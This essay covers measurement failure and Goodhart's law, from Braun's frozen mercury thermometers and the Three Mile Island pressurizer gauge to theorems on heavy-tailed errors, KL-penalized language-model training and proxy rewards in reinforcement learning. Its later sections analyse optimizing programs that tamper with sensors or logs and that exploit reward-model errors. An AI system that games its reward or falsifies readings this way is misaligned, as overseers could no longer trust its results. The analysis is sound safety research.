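A mercury thermometer's scale is based on the volume of liquid mercury, which changes by about one part in 10,000 for each degree Fahrenheit. Mercury shrinks by 4 percent when it freezes, so the thermometer shows 400 degrees of extra cold. Nobody measured the true temperature of Braun's mixtures. In *Observations on Mr. Hutchins's Experiments for Determining the Degree of Cold*, Cavendish judged from later experiments with similar mixtures that Braun's could not have been many degrees below −40. No accurate reading could have been nearly as low as −556, and the winter air in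 St Petersburg was within a few degrees of the point where the false readings began.

Below that point, the reading depended mainly on how much of the mercury had frozen. Braun found that he could get very low readings even with weak acid by moving the thermometer through several glasses of snow and acid. The reading fell to −148 in the first glass, and the mercury froze completely in the fourth. Blagden explained that each glass was cold enough to freeze some of the mercury but did not stay cold long enough to freeze it all, so the fourth glass did not have to be colder than the first.

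Frozen mercury could also make the reading move in the wrong direction. In Siberia in the winter of 1737, Johann Gmelin's thermometer stood at −46 °F for two days, dropped to −108 at noon, and had risen to −19 half an hour later. According to Blagden, the mercury had frozen fast in the tube. When the air warmed, the thin thread there melted first and sank into the space left by the shrunken mercury in the bulb, which lowered the reading by 62 degrees.

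Braun had evidence against his mercury readings. He also used thermometers filled with alcohol, which does not freeze at these temperatures, and they fell much less than the mercury ones. Blagden says this perplexed Braun. Braun still reported that his alcohol thermometers sank to between −100 and −150, which later experimenters could not reproduce. Blagden suspected that Braun's belief in the great cold had affected these figures too.

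Thomas Hutchins repeated Braun's method in Canada in 1775 and, like Braun, could not determine the temperature at which mercury freezes. He tried again in 1781 with an apparatus from Cavendish, a thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury. It relied on a freezing liquid staying at one temperature until it is all solid, which Cavendish had checked with melted tin and lead. Cavendish also had Hutchins put a second mercury thermometer directly into the cold mixture, to show whether the mixture was still cold enough.

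In the first experiment the inner thermometer stayed at −40 °F for about half an hour, while the outer one kept sinking for most of that time. In another, the outer thermometer reached −450 although the mixture was never colder than −46, so at least 404 degrees of the fall came from freezing. (Cavendish put the true figure about 25 degrees lower, after allowing for faults in the thermometer.) When the instruments came back to London, he and several witnesses checked them in boiling and freezing water. The inner thermometer's boiling point was slightly wrong, and the correction moved the freezing point of mercury to about −38⅔, which he rounded to −39. The modern value is −37.9 °F. (The biography gives −38.87, which is an older figure in degrees Celsius.)

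The method failed in four of Hutchins's experiments. The mercury in the inner thermometer froze before the mercury around it, because a liquid can cool a few degrees below its freezing point without turning solid. The inner thermometer's reading then plunged as well, once to −79. Matthew Guthrie, a physician in St Petersburg, apparently had the same problem. His thermometer's reading fell below −305 while the mercury around it was still liquid. He concluded that mercury must freeze at an even lower temperature, and that people who had seen it freeze in ordinary winters had used impure mercury.

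Blagden advised using alcohol thermometers for this work in future. He also noted that if Braun had started with one, it would have fallen only a few degrees in the mixture. Braun would probably have given up, and "we might very possibly to this day have remained ignorant that quicksilver would freeze".

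## How this failure differs from tampering, wrong targets and noise

Joseph Adam Braun got a reading of −556 °F because the mercury in his thermometer shrank as it froze. He took the reading honestly, and temperature was the quantity he wanted to know. Repeating the measurement would not have removed the error, because this happens every time mercury freezes. Tampering, measuring the wrong quantity or random error could each have produced the same reading, but these failures have different causes and need different remedies.

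### The four Goodhart effects

Manheim and Garrabrant start from a simple model of Goodhart's law, in which somebody accepts every state whose score reaches a threshold and rejects the rest. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together:

- *Regressional.* The score is the goal plus random noise, so high scores come partly from lucky noise.
- *Extremal.* High scores come from unusual states, where the relation that people saw in ordinary states no longer holds.
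- *Causal.* Somebody acts on the system, and the action breaks the link between score and goal. A teacher who changes the marks in the register teaches the pupils nothing.
- *Adversarial.* Another party with its own goals exploits the score. In a popular story, which may not be true, the British in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Readings outside the range of validity fail mainly through the extremal mechanism, but the match is not exact, because the four types describe how an optimizer reached a state. Suppose a buyer compares a thousand fields and picks the one with the highest moisture reading, which turns out to be a salt marsh. This effect is extremal because the buyer only selected a field. If a program spreads the salt itself, Manheim and Garrabrant would call the effect causal. If the program is an agent working for a reward, it fits their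 model of the cobra effect, in which the agent finds a cause of the score that used to be constant and changes it. The same amount of salt distorts the probe's reading equally in all three cases, since the range of validity depends only on the state of the field.

### Two forms of the extremal effect

The extremal type has two forms. In *model insufficiency*, as with the farm's monitor, a single relation holds everywhere but the formula in use is accurate only near the data. In the notation used so far,

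*R(s)* = *Q(s)* + *E(s)*,

where the error *E(s)* is small in the states that people observed and larger elsewhere. Extrapolated calibration, as with the 2010 diamond scale, fits this description well.

In a *change of regime*, the relation itself is different beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant write the goal *G* in terms of the score *M*:

*G* = *M* + *x* if *M* ≤ *a*, and *G* = *M* + *y* if *M* > *a*.

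If the wind gauge in their example is accurate up to 60 metres per second and reads 15 too low above that, then *a* is 60, *x* is 0 and *y* is 15. A reading of 65 then means a wind of 80.

The two forms differ in how much people can learn from ordinary conditions. Under model insufficiency, more precise data from the familiar range may reveal the true curve, although Manheim and Garrabrant note that a limited range makes this harder. Under a change of regime, even perfect data from one side of the boundary may not show what happens on the other. Braun could have studied the expansion of liquid mercury for years without learning that it shrinks by 4 percent when it freezes.

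Saturation, fold-back and damage look like changes of regime, and an amplifier that reaches its supply voltage plainly is one. But the simple formula describes them badly:

- A saturated instrument gives one reading for many values of the measurand, so no single correction *y* can recover the right one.
- In fold-back, the boundary lies in the measurand rather than the reading. A Geiger counter that shows 337 counts per second may be past its peak, although 337 is well below any threshold *a* that an engineer would set.
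- After damage, an instrument gives a different reading in the same conditions as before, so the error depends on the instrument's history as well as on the reading.

The Geiger counter also blurs the distinction. It obeys one formula at every radiation level, so a technician who assumes that the count equals the true rate has an insufficient model. Knowing the right formula would correct the error at low rates. It would not be enough near the ceiling of a saturating counter, where tiny errors in the count cause large errors in the estimated rate, or for a folded-back count, which fits two true rates. Whether a reading can be corrected therefore depends less on which form the failure takes than on whether the reading still contains enough information.

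Interference can be either a change of regime or model insufficiency. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss a metric with an additional cause that people have ignored. They count the result as a change of regime if the cause acts nonlinearly, and as model insufficiency if it only varies differently from the error people had assumed. The thermocouple's frozen terminals are a case of model insufficiency, because the meter's formula had replaced a variable with a constant 25 °C.

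### The gap between the measurand and the goal

The wind-gauge example is about wind *damage*. The gauge may give the wrong wind speed, and wind speed may also be a poor guide to damage. Manheim and Garrabrant's model has only a metric and a goal, so it combines both errors into one difference. To separate them, let *G(s)* now stand for how well state *s* serves the user. There can be a gap between the reading *R* and the measurand *Q*, and another between *Q* and *G*.

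Another of their examples involves only the gap between measurand and goal. Near the ground, wind speed depends on height in a learnable way, but the relation changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the part of the air that the ground directly affects. Someone who uses height as a proxy for wind speed will misjudge the wind above that layer even with a perfect altimeter. The locked office was similar because the thermometer was accurate but nobody was inside to be comfortable.

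Someone who discovers that a reading has misled them will not always know which kind of failure caused it. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American commercial nuclear power plant, people argued over this question for years.

### An accurate gauge at Three Mile Island

The Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania heated water under such high pressure, normally 2,155 pounds per square inch, that the water did not boil. A tank called the pressurizer maintained the pressure. It usually held 800 cubic feet of water with 700 cubic feet of steam above it, according to *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. Water filled the rest of the cooling system, including the vessel around the reactor core. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains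 that the designers therefore saw no need for a gauge to show whether water covered the core. The operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer instead.

A little arithmetic shows why this normally works. Let *W* be the volume of water in the whole system, *V* the volume of all the pipes and vessels outside the pressurizer, and *B* the volume of any steam bubbles in them. The water in the pressurizer is whatever does not fit elsewhere:

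*L* = *W* − (*V* − *B*) = *W* − *V* + *B*.

*V* is fixed and *B* is normally zero, so at a steady temperature *L* rises and falls with *W*. If the water outside the pressurizer starts to boil, *L* can rise while *W* falls. Suppose 10 cubic metres of water leak out while 12 cubic metres of steam form. The pressurizer gains 2 cubic metres of water, and because it is 2.12 metres across, its level rises by 56 centimetres.

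At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to reduce it, then stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute, while the level in the pressurizer kept rising. The operators had learned in training not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because that would make the pressure hard to control. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, an operator shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The operators also began draining water from the system.

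In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of water escaped through the valve and the drain, over a third of the system's capacity. The injection pumps replaced only part of it. From the 10th minute to the 73rd, the gauge read 360 to 390 inches on a 400-inch scale, well above the normal range of 200 to 260. Water no longer covered the upper part of the core, which overheated, and the metal casing failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the emergency pumps running, even with the valve stuck open.

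Afterwards, several investigators suspected the gauge, since it had shown a nearly full tank while much of the system was full of steam. It worked by comparing the weight of the water in the tank with the weight of the water in a narrow tube outside. If the tube had lost water, the gauge would have read too high. Anderson (1986), in *Analysis of TMI-2 Pressurizer Level Indications*, examined four possible faults for the US Department of Energy:

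- Hydrogen dissolved in the tube might have bubbled out and pushed water with it. An earlier calculation put the largest possible error at 57 inches, and that assumed a sudden drop in pressure, whereas the actual drop took half an hour.
- Water in the tube might have boiled away, but the tube was far too cool for this, except perhaps in its top few centimetres.
- A surge of pressure might have damaged the tube, but the surge was much too slow and the tube had passed a test at 9,000 pounds per square inch.
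- Heat might have damaged the electronics, but similar units stayed within 5 percent during a day in hotter steam.

The tank had three separate sensors, which agreed to within 22 centimetres at 43 minutes and 13 centimetres at 433 minutes, on a scale of about 10 metres. Any fault would have had to affect all three almost equally. Experiments on a scaled-down system and computer calculations also produced a similar rise in level. Anderson concluded that the gauge had been accurate to within about 4 percent of its scale. Some of the tank's electric heaters had tripped, which critics took as a sign that the tank was empty. Anderson ruled out that explanation but could not find the actual cause.

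The gauge did go off the top of its scale between about the sixth and tenth minutes. This was ordinary saturation, but the operators had already cut the injection by then.

Their attempts to lower the level made matters worse. In a system full of water, letting some out lowers the level. At Three Mile Island the water was at its boiling point, so losing more of it made room for more steam. Anderson reports that injecting less water and draining more left the system with more and more steam. The operators were in much the same position as the X-ray controller on the wrong side of its counter's peak, except that their instrument was working.

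Where the failure lay depends on what the gauge was meant to measure. If its measurand was the height of the water in one tank, the gauge stayed within its range of validity, and the failure lay between the measurand and the goal of keeping the core covered. But the operators intended to measure how much water was in the system. If that was the measurand, steam elsewhere was an influence quantity that took the procedure far outside its range of validity. Both descriptions are correct, but the first is more useful to a technician, who would otherwise look for a fault in a sound instrument. The second is more useful to an operator, who needs to know that the reading is valid only while there is no steam outside the tank.

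The light for the relief valve had the same weakness. It correctly showed that the control system had signaled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

The regulator's response fits this diagnosis. Later in 1979, the NRC's *Discussion of TMI Lessons Learned Short Term Requirements* called for a meter to show how close the cooling water was to boiling. It also required a direct indication of the relief valve's position or of flow in the pipe behind it. It asked for proposals for an indicator of core cooling that would work from normal operation to a completely uncovered core. The only change it asked for in the pressurizer gauge itself was a more dependable power supply.

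These additions could mislead too. At a later NRC meeting, a speaker pointed out that the boiling meter alone can give a false warning, because overcooling also shrinks the water, empties the pressurizer and brings the rest of the system to its boiling point. A member of the ACRS, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, objected that the proposed reactor vessel gauges were also ambiguous, although the committee supported continuing the programme.

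The operators had evidence that the level had stopped tracking the amount of water. The pressure was falling, which does not normally happen while the pressurizer fills. George Kunder, the technical superintendent, arrived at about 4:45 a.m. and later testified that he had never seen a high level together with a low pressure. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant had seen it in 1977, when a relief valve of the same kind stuck open, the level rose while the pressure fell, and they cut the injection. That reactor was running at 9 percent power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, also analysed the combination more than a year before the accident. According to the President's Commission, neither the manufacturer nor the regulator passed a warning on to other plants.

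### Where tampering begins

Tampering means changing an instrument, its input or its record to change the reading. During the accident, the operators tried to lower the pressurizer level by changing the flow of water, not by altering the gauge or its record. Some cases are borderline. Suppose the furnace program again has to get the highest temperature reading it can from a thermocouple that its maker guarantees up to 1,100 °C.

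- It heats the whole furnace to 1,250 °C. The wires deteriorate, and the meter shows 1,300.
- It turns one burner so that the flame touches only the thermocouple. The meter shows 1,050, while the steel stays at 800.
- It leaves the furnace at 800 °C and writes 1,050 in the log.

Most people would call the false log entry tampering and the overheated furnace a mistake. The flame on the thermocouple and the chilled control room from earlier sections are harder to classify.

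| Case | Does the reading change because the steel does? | Does the program reach the instrument or record? | Is the state outside the range of validity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheated furnace | Mostly | Only with heat | Yes |
| Chilled control room | No | Only with cold | Yes |
| Flame on the thermocouple | No | Only with heat | Yes |
| False log entry | No | Yes | No |

Physical access to the instrument is a poor test of tampering. Locking the meter in a cabinet would not stop the program from aiming the flame, because it can do so with the same burner controls it needs for legitimate work. A technician who cleans and recalibrates the thermocouple handles it far more than the program does, but is not tampering.

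The causal path is more informative. In the overheated furnace, most of the rise in the reading comes from hotter steel. A flame on the thermocouple or a false entry in the log bypasses the steel. Manheim and Garrabrant call such cases *metric manipulation*, in which somebody sets the metric without affecting anything else that matters, as the teacher did with the marks. But an accident can follow the same path. If a burner slips on its mount and the flame hits the thermocouple, the reading bypasses the steel even though nobody has tampered with anything.

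The accident differs from the fraud in intent. Ruining the wires by overheating the furnace permanently changes the instrument, but it isn't tampering if nobody intended the damage. This test is hard to apply to a simple program that tries burner positions and keeps the one with the highest reading, because the program has no intentions in the ordinary sense.

Instead of asking about intent, we can ask whether the program would still prefer an action if the meter always showed the true temperature of the steel. It would still overheat the furnace, since 1,250 °C scores higher than any lower temperature, but it would no longer aim a burner at the thermocouple or chill the room. This test works on programs that understand nothing, but it is too broad. With an accurate monitor, the farm program from the previous section would stop at five bags of fertilizer instead of using ten, so the test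 would count the extra bags as tampering, although nobody would call fertilizing a field tampering.

Combining the causal path with this test comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "tampering". An action is then tampering if it changes the reading by a route that bypasses the measurand and the optimizer prefers it for that reason. So salting the field and chilling the room both tamper with the instrument's input, at least when whoever does it knows the effect. Whether the word also fits a program that found the salt by trial and error is mostly a matter of taste, and the probe's error is the same either way.

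Tampering is an action and being out of range is a condition of the world, so the two can occur together or separately. The false log entry is tampering, even though the thermocouple works perfectly. The overheated furnace is out of range without any tampering, and the flame on the thermocouple can be both. A password on the log prevents only the false entry.

### Lucky errors inside the range

Noise can also make an optimizer's result look better than it is, even when the instrument stays within its range of validity. Suppose the thermocouple's readings vary randomly around the true temperature with a standard deviation of 5 °C, which roughly matches an uncertainty of ±10 °C at 95 percent. A program tries 100 burner settings, all of which heat the steel to 800 °C, and keeps the one with the highest reading. On average, the highest of 100 readings lies about 2.5 standard deviations above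 the mean, so the program reports about 812.5 °C.

This is the regressional effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the most fundamental of the four. They say that no choice of inexact metric can avoid it. But more measurement can shrink it. If the program takes 25 readings at each setting and averages them, the standard deviation falls by a factor of √25, to 1 °C, and the best average comes out at about 802.5. Measuring the winning setting again also shows that its high reading was luck, because the new readings scatter around 800.

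Random error does limited harm even without these precautions. Let the true temperatures of the settings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_Q, and let the error be independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For a setting whose reading is *d* degrees above the average, the expected true temperature is above the average by

*d* × σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ²).

With σ_Q at 20 °C and σ at 5 °C, the fraction is 400/425, or 0.94, so a reading 40 degrees above average suggests steel about 38 degrees hotter than average. Because the fraction is always positive, a higher reading still indicates hotter steel on average under these assumptions. On the over-fertilized field, by contrast, a higher reading meant a smaller harvest.

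Outside the range, averaging repeated readings does not remove the error. If the terminals are frozen, the average of 10,000 readings is still 825 °C for steel at 800 °C, and the small scatter in that average makes it look more trustworthy. The same applies to the thousand states from the previous section whose errors ran from −100 to +100 °C. The program picks the most favorable error there too, but the error belongs to the state and recurs in every reading.

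*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* groups the regressional and extremal effects together as mistakes of over-optimization that people should be able to avoid. The grouping is fair in that both can happen without an opponent, but they require different remedies. A user can reduce random error by taking more readings with the same instrument, but needs a different instrument or some knowledge of the conditions to deal with an error that repeats.

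Some repeatable errors also occur inside the range. A calibration curve may give temperatures 8 °C too high near 900 °C every time and still be within its stated uncertainty of ±10 °C. A program that searches finely enough will find that spot and keep returning to it, and averaging repeated readings won't reveal the error. The error is still limited in size because the stated uncertainty covers it.

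## How large the damage can become

Random error did little harm in the furnace example because it followed a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. When large errors are more common, harder optimization can be useless, or can undo the gains from gentler optimization.

Suppose that half of the burner settings heat the steel to 800 °C and the other half to 810 °C. A program chooses at random among the settings whose reading is above some threshold, so a higher threshold means harder optimization. The error is independent of the steel's temperature and follows one of three distributions:

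- Normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 °C.
- Exponential, where the chance of an error above *x* degrees is e^(−*x*/5).
- A power law, where every error is at least 5 degrees and the chance of one above *x* is (5/*x*)³.

The table gives the average true temperature of the setting that the program chooses.

| Reading must exceed (°C) | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
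|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 805.0 | 805.0 | 805.0 |
| 815 | 809.9 | 808.8 | 809.6 |
| 820 | 810.0 | 808.8 | 808.9 |
| 840 | 810.0 | 808.8 | 807.0 |
| 910 | 810.0 | 808.8 | 805.7 |
| 1,810 | 810.0 | 808.8 | 805.1 |

To pass a threshold of 840, a cooler setting needs an error above 40 degrees and a hotter one an error above 30. With normal errors, the hotter setting is about 1.6 million times as likely to pass. With exponential errors, it is 7.4 times as likely at every threshold above 810. With power-law errors, it is only 2.4 times as likely at 840, and the advantage disappears as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 1,810, almost any setting that passes does so because of a huge error, so its reading gives almost no information about the steel.

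### Light and heavy tails

The *tail* of a distribution is the probability of values above *x* when *x* is large. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential. In symbols, e^(*cx*) × P(*E* > *x*) grows without limit for every positive *c*. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about selecting states whose reading *R* = *Q* + *E* is above a threshold *t*, where *Q* is any true value that somebody wants to raise and *E* is the error. Both theorems assume that *Q* and *E* are independent and that *Q* has a finite mean.

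The benign theorem also assumes that *Q* has no upper limit and that P(*E* > *t* + 1)/P(*E* > *t*) goes to zero as *t* grows. Under these assumptions, the average *Q* of the selected states grows without limit. Normal errors meet the second condition, but exponential errors do not. For any level *c*, a state with *Q* below *c* needs an error above *t* − *c* to pass, while a state with *Q* above *c* + 1 passes with any error above *t* − *c* − 1. The larger error becomes vastly rarer than the smaller one as *t* rises, so the share of selected states with *Q* below *c* goes to zero. The average therefore eventually passes any level.

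The other theorem assumes instead that the error is *subexponential*, which means roughly that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. It also assumes that *Q* has a much lighter tail than *E*, meaning that for some *p* above 1, *t*^*p* × P(*Q* > *t*)/P(*E* > *t*) goes to zero as *t* grows. Under these assumptions, the average *Q* of the selected states returns to the average over all states as the selection threshold *t* rises. At a very high threshold, a state with a moderate true value *q* passes with probability P(*E* > *t* − *q*), which is almost the same as P(*E* > *t*). All moderate states therefore pass at about the same rate, so selection barely changes their mix. The rest of the proof shows that states with extreme values of *Q* are too rare to affect the average in the limit.

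This outcome, which Kwa and colleagues named "catastrophic", is only as bad as not optimizing at all. Selection with independent errors never does worse than a random choice, because a state with a higher *Q* always has at least as good a chance of passing. Proving this is an exercise in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an online essay on the same model.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated the model by drawing up to 65,536 random states and keeping the one with the highest reading. In most runs, the standard deviation of the true value was twice that of the error. With normal errors, the true value rose steadily with the number of draws. With heavy-tailed errors, it usually rose and then began to fall after 100 to 1,000 draws. One error distribution had such a heavy tail that selection never noticeably raised the true value.

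Selecting hard on a reading can backfire even when the reading correlates highly with the true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1 with an independent power-law error. If the correlation is *ρ*, harder selection can start to backfire once the fraction of candidates kept falls below roughly √(1/*ρ*² − 1). For a correlation of 0.99, that is the top 14 percent. Safely keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of about 0.99995. The problem goes away if the true value has a heavier tail than the error, because the most extreme readings then come mostly from extreme true values.

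### Training with a KL penalty

Developers who train a language model to raise a score often subtract a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. A *policy* *π* gives the probability of each possible output *x*, and *π₀* is the earlier policy. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between them is

*D*(*π*‖*π₀*) = Σ *π*(*x*) ln(*π*(*x*)/*π₀*(*x*)).

The KL divergence *D* between two policies is zero when they are identical. Training with a KL penalty searches for the policy that maximizes the average reading minus *β* × *D*, where *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

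Kwa and colleagues prove that if readings under the earlier policy are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reading and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the earlier policy. Such a policy makes outputs with enormous readings slightly more likely. The result does not require independence.

Suppose the chance of a reading above *x* is 1/*x*³ under the earlier policy, so readings above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. A new policy that produces them 1 percent of the time raises the average reading by about 15, with a divergence of 0.15 from the earlier policy. Another policy that produces readings above a million once in 100,000 outputs raises the average by about the same amount, with a divergence of 0.0003. If the readings followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 15 would require a divergence of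 at least 112.5.

The second policy behaves like the earlier one in 99,999 of 100,000 outputs. If the true value is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change the average true value, so the rise in the reading is almost entirely error. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them.

The benign case carries over as well. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the old probability of each output by e^(*R*/*β*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Because *R* = *Q* + *E*, this factor is e^(*Q*/*β*) × e^(*E*/*β*). If *Q* and *E* are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of *Q*, which shifts just as if training had used the true value. For light-tailed *Q* and *E*, with no upper limit on *Q*, Kwa and colleagues conclude that the average *Q* grows without limit as *β* approaches zero. (An exponential error can break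 this argument even though it counts as light-tailed, because below some *β* the average of e^(*E*/*β*) is infinite and no best policy exists.)

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models, which are trained to score text. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. The researchers also trained a small language model on a score with an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Despite a KL penalty, the score passed a billion as the text filled up with "the".

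Light tails have not always prevented damage, though. In other researchers' experiments, true quality fell when training optimized too hard against a reward model. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward model's errors were not independent of the true value.

### Errors that depend on the state

It is reasonable to assume that electrical noise in a meter is independent of the true value, but outside the range of validity, the error usually depends on the same conditions as the true value. On the over-fertilized farm, the number of bags determined both the error and the harvest. With unlimited fertilizer, selecting for higher and higher readings would therefore lower the true yield without limit, even if a random search would almost never try that many bags.

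Errors can also cause trouble when they are light-tailed and average zero in every state. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 burner settings heat the steel to 800 °C, and that the meter's error at those settings is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The remaining setting has a fault that leaves the steel at 700 °C and raises the standard deviation of the meter's error to 30 °C.

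| Reading must exceed (°C) | Share of faulty settings among those that pass | Average true temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0.1% | 799.9 |
| 803 | 0.02% | 800.0 |
| 804 | 0.8% | 799.2 |
| 805 | 45% | 755 |
| 806 | 99.5% | 700.5 |

Up to 803 degrees, selection makes a faulty setting less likely. At 806 degrees, nearly every setting that passes is faulty, because a good setting would need an error of six standard deviations to pass, while a faulty one needs only about three and a half.

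Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the instrument errs only for mediocre states, those with true values between −1 and 1. True value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. Very high readings then come almost entirely from mediocre states. They state that the average true value of the selected states tends to 0 as selection gets stricter, but it should tend to 1, because states near the top of the mediocre range need a smaller error to be selected. In either case, stricter selection eventually stops raising the average true value. If every state had this error, the average would rise without limit, so making the instrument more accurate for the best states makes the optimized result worse.

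The result can be arbitrarily bad. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but a slightly heavier tail at lower true values. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected states falls towards minus infinity. Checking the mean and variance of the error at every true value would not reveal the problem.

A normal distribution can hide this danger. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let *Q* and *E* be jointly normal with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. When *a* is larger than *b*, the average true value of the selected states grows roughly as

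*t* × (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

The condition *a* > *b* guarantees that *a* + *c*, the covariance between the reading and the true value, is positive. If it were negative, the true value would fall as the reading rose, and tests under ordinary conditions would show this. Outside the range of validity, the relation itself changes, and those tests don't detect the change.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that a heavier tail is not always worse when errors depend on the true value, *Q*. In their example, *Q* is never negative, and errors tend to be large where *Q* is small. If the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*², the average true value at a threshold of 100 is about one ten-thousandth. The lighter tail 1/*x*³ lowers it to about one millionth.

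### What a cap on the reading does

A developer can prevent enormous readings by counting every reading above some cap as equal to the cap. A policy then can't raise its average much through rare outputs, because an output that occurs once in 100,000 times can no longer add much to it. The cap has to apply to each reading, because if a developer caps only the average, a policy can still reach that cap through a few enormous readings with almost no KL penalty.

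A cap, like a saturated instrument, removes the reward for going further but does not prevent it. Suppose the farm's monitor counts any reading above 4.5 tonnes as 4.5. Five bags of fertilizer reach the cap and add 2.5 tonnes to the harvest. Twenty bags get the same score, although they reduce the harvest by 20 tonnes. A program that gets a small bonus for emptying the warehouse will use all twenty.

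Uncertainty can also push a program past the cap. If rain may wash away up to half of the fertilizer, a program that maximizes the average capped reading will spread ten bags so that at least five remain. In a dry year, all ten remain and the farm gains nothing.

Once the reading is capped, its tail is therefore a poor guide to the possible damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the error is the reading minus the true value, so if the reading cannot become very large, the largest errors come from the worst true values. Capping can also remove information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program whose rewards stay within fixed limits, so that a ruinous loss is penalized no more than a large one.

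### Proxy rewards in reinforcement learning

Harder optimization can also make the true outcome worse without heavy tails or random errors. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues explained geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) how maximizing a proxy reward can first raise and then lower the true reward.

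A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and any reward rises steadily in one direction through it. If the directions of the proxy and true rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight along the proxy's direction raises both. Eventually the path hits a face and has to bend along it. The proxy still rises, but more slowly, and the true reward may start to fall. If it doesn't, it may still do so at a later bend.

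Karwowski and colleagues tested small simulated environments, such as grids and branching trees, with random pairs of rewards. They blended each pair to create proxies at different distances from the true reward. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization of the proxy increased. This was less common when the proxy was close to the true reward.

They also found a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the true direction is at most an angle *θ* from the proxy's, and the path has bent by an angle *φ*. In the worst case the path is *φ* + *θ* away from the true direction, so the true reward is sure to keep rising only while *φ* + *θ* is below 90 degrees. This is equivalent to cos *φ* > sin *θ*, where cos *φ* is the proxy's current rate of increase divided by its rate in a straight line. If *θ* is 30 degrees, training should stop when the proxy is rising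 at less than half its straight-line rate. On a path of steepest ascent the rate never recovers, so further training would not restore the guarantee.

The rule prevented a drop in every experiment, but on average it gave up 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment, because it guards against the worst true reward within the angle. It also needs a correct limit on *θ*. A developer who guesses too small an angle may get no protection.

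### How much an imperfect objective can achieve

Testing a learned reward on typical data does not limit the damage. Fluri and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low average error does not guarantee low *regret*, the gap between the best achievable true reward and the true reward the trained system gets. For example, a state that makes up one millionth of the data and has an error of 10,000 adds only 0.01 to the average error. A system that learns to reach that state incurs the full error of 10,000 every time it does so.

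*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a lower bound on how much information a safe objective must contain. In its model, a designer fixes a reward for outcomes in advance, and an agent that fully understands its environment then maximizes it. Let *p* be the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that the agent could bring about any one particular outcome. To keep the true value above a safety threshold, the objective must contain at least *d*/*p* bits of information about the true reward, where *d* is larger when good outcomes are rarer. The 1/*p* factor arises because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible, so must identify good ones for many situations.

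The size of this requirement depends heavily on the assumed values. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a typical score of 0.01 for an agent that pursues an unrelated goal, and *p* at one in a billion, the theorem requires about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is not a serious obstacle. But the paper's example of a coding agent requires millions or billions of terabytes, because it assumes that specifying even one safe outcome might take terabytes.

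The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. A designer who learned that steel at 800 °C is good would then learn nothing about steel at 801 °C. In a second version, outcomes in the same group can share a reward, but the groups are still independent. Real preferences have much more structure, which should reduce the information needed, though nobody has shown by how much.

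The same paper proves that an imperfect objective can still be useful to an agent with limited capability. The proof assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes. The agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best before anyone knows the environment or the true reward. It then maximizes *λ* times the proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from that starting mixture, so a small *λ* means weak optimization. If there is some chance that the starting policies differ in true value, for any positive limit on information, some proxy and some *λ* give a better average result than the starting mixture. For a very small *λ*, the change in true value is approximately *λ* times the covariance between the proxy and true values of the starting policies. Any proxy for which this covariance is positive on average therefore helps when optimization is weak enough.

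This is encouraging for weak optimization, but the theorem does not guarantee that a particular proxy will help, and it gives no way to find the right *λ*. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require the full description of the goal that the proxy was meant to replace. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI systems need to limit optimization before reaching that point. Their view that the harmful case is a plausible default is harder to support, because the tail results they rely on cover particular distributions, and not knowing the tail of an error is no evidence that it is heavy.

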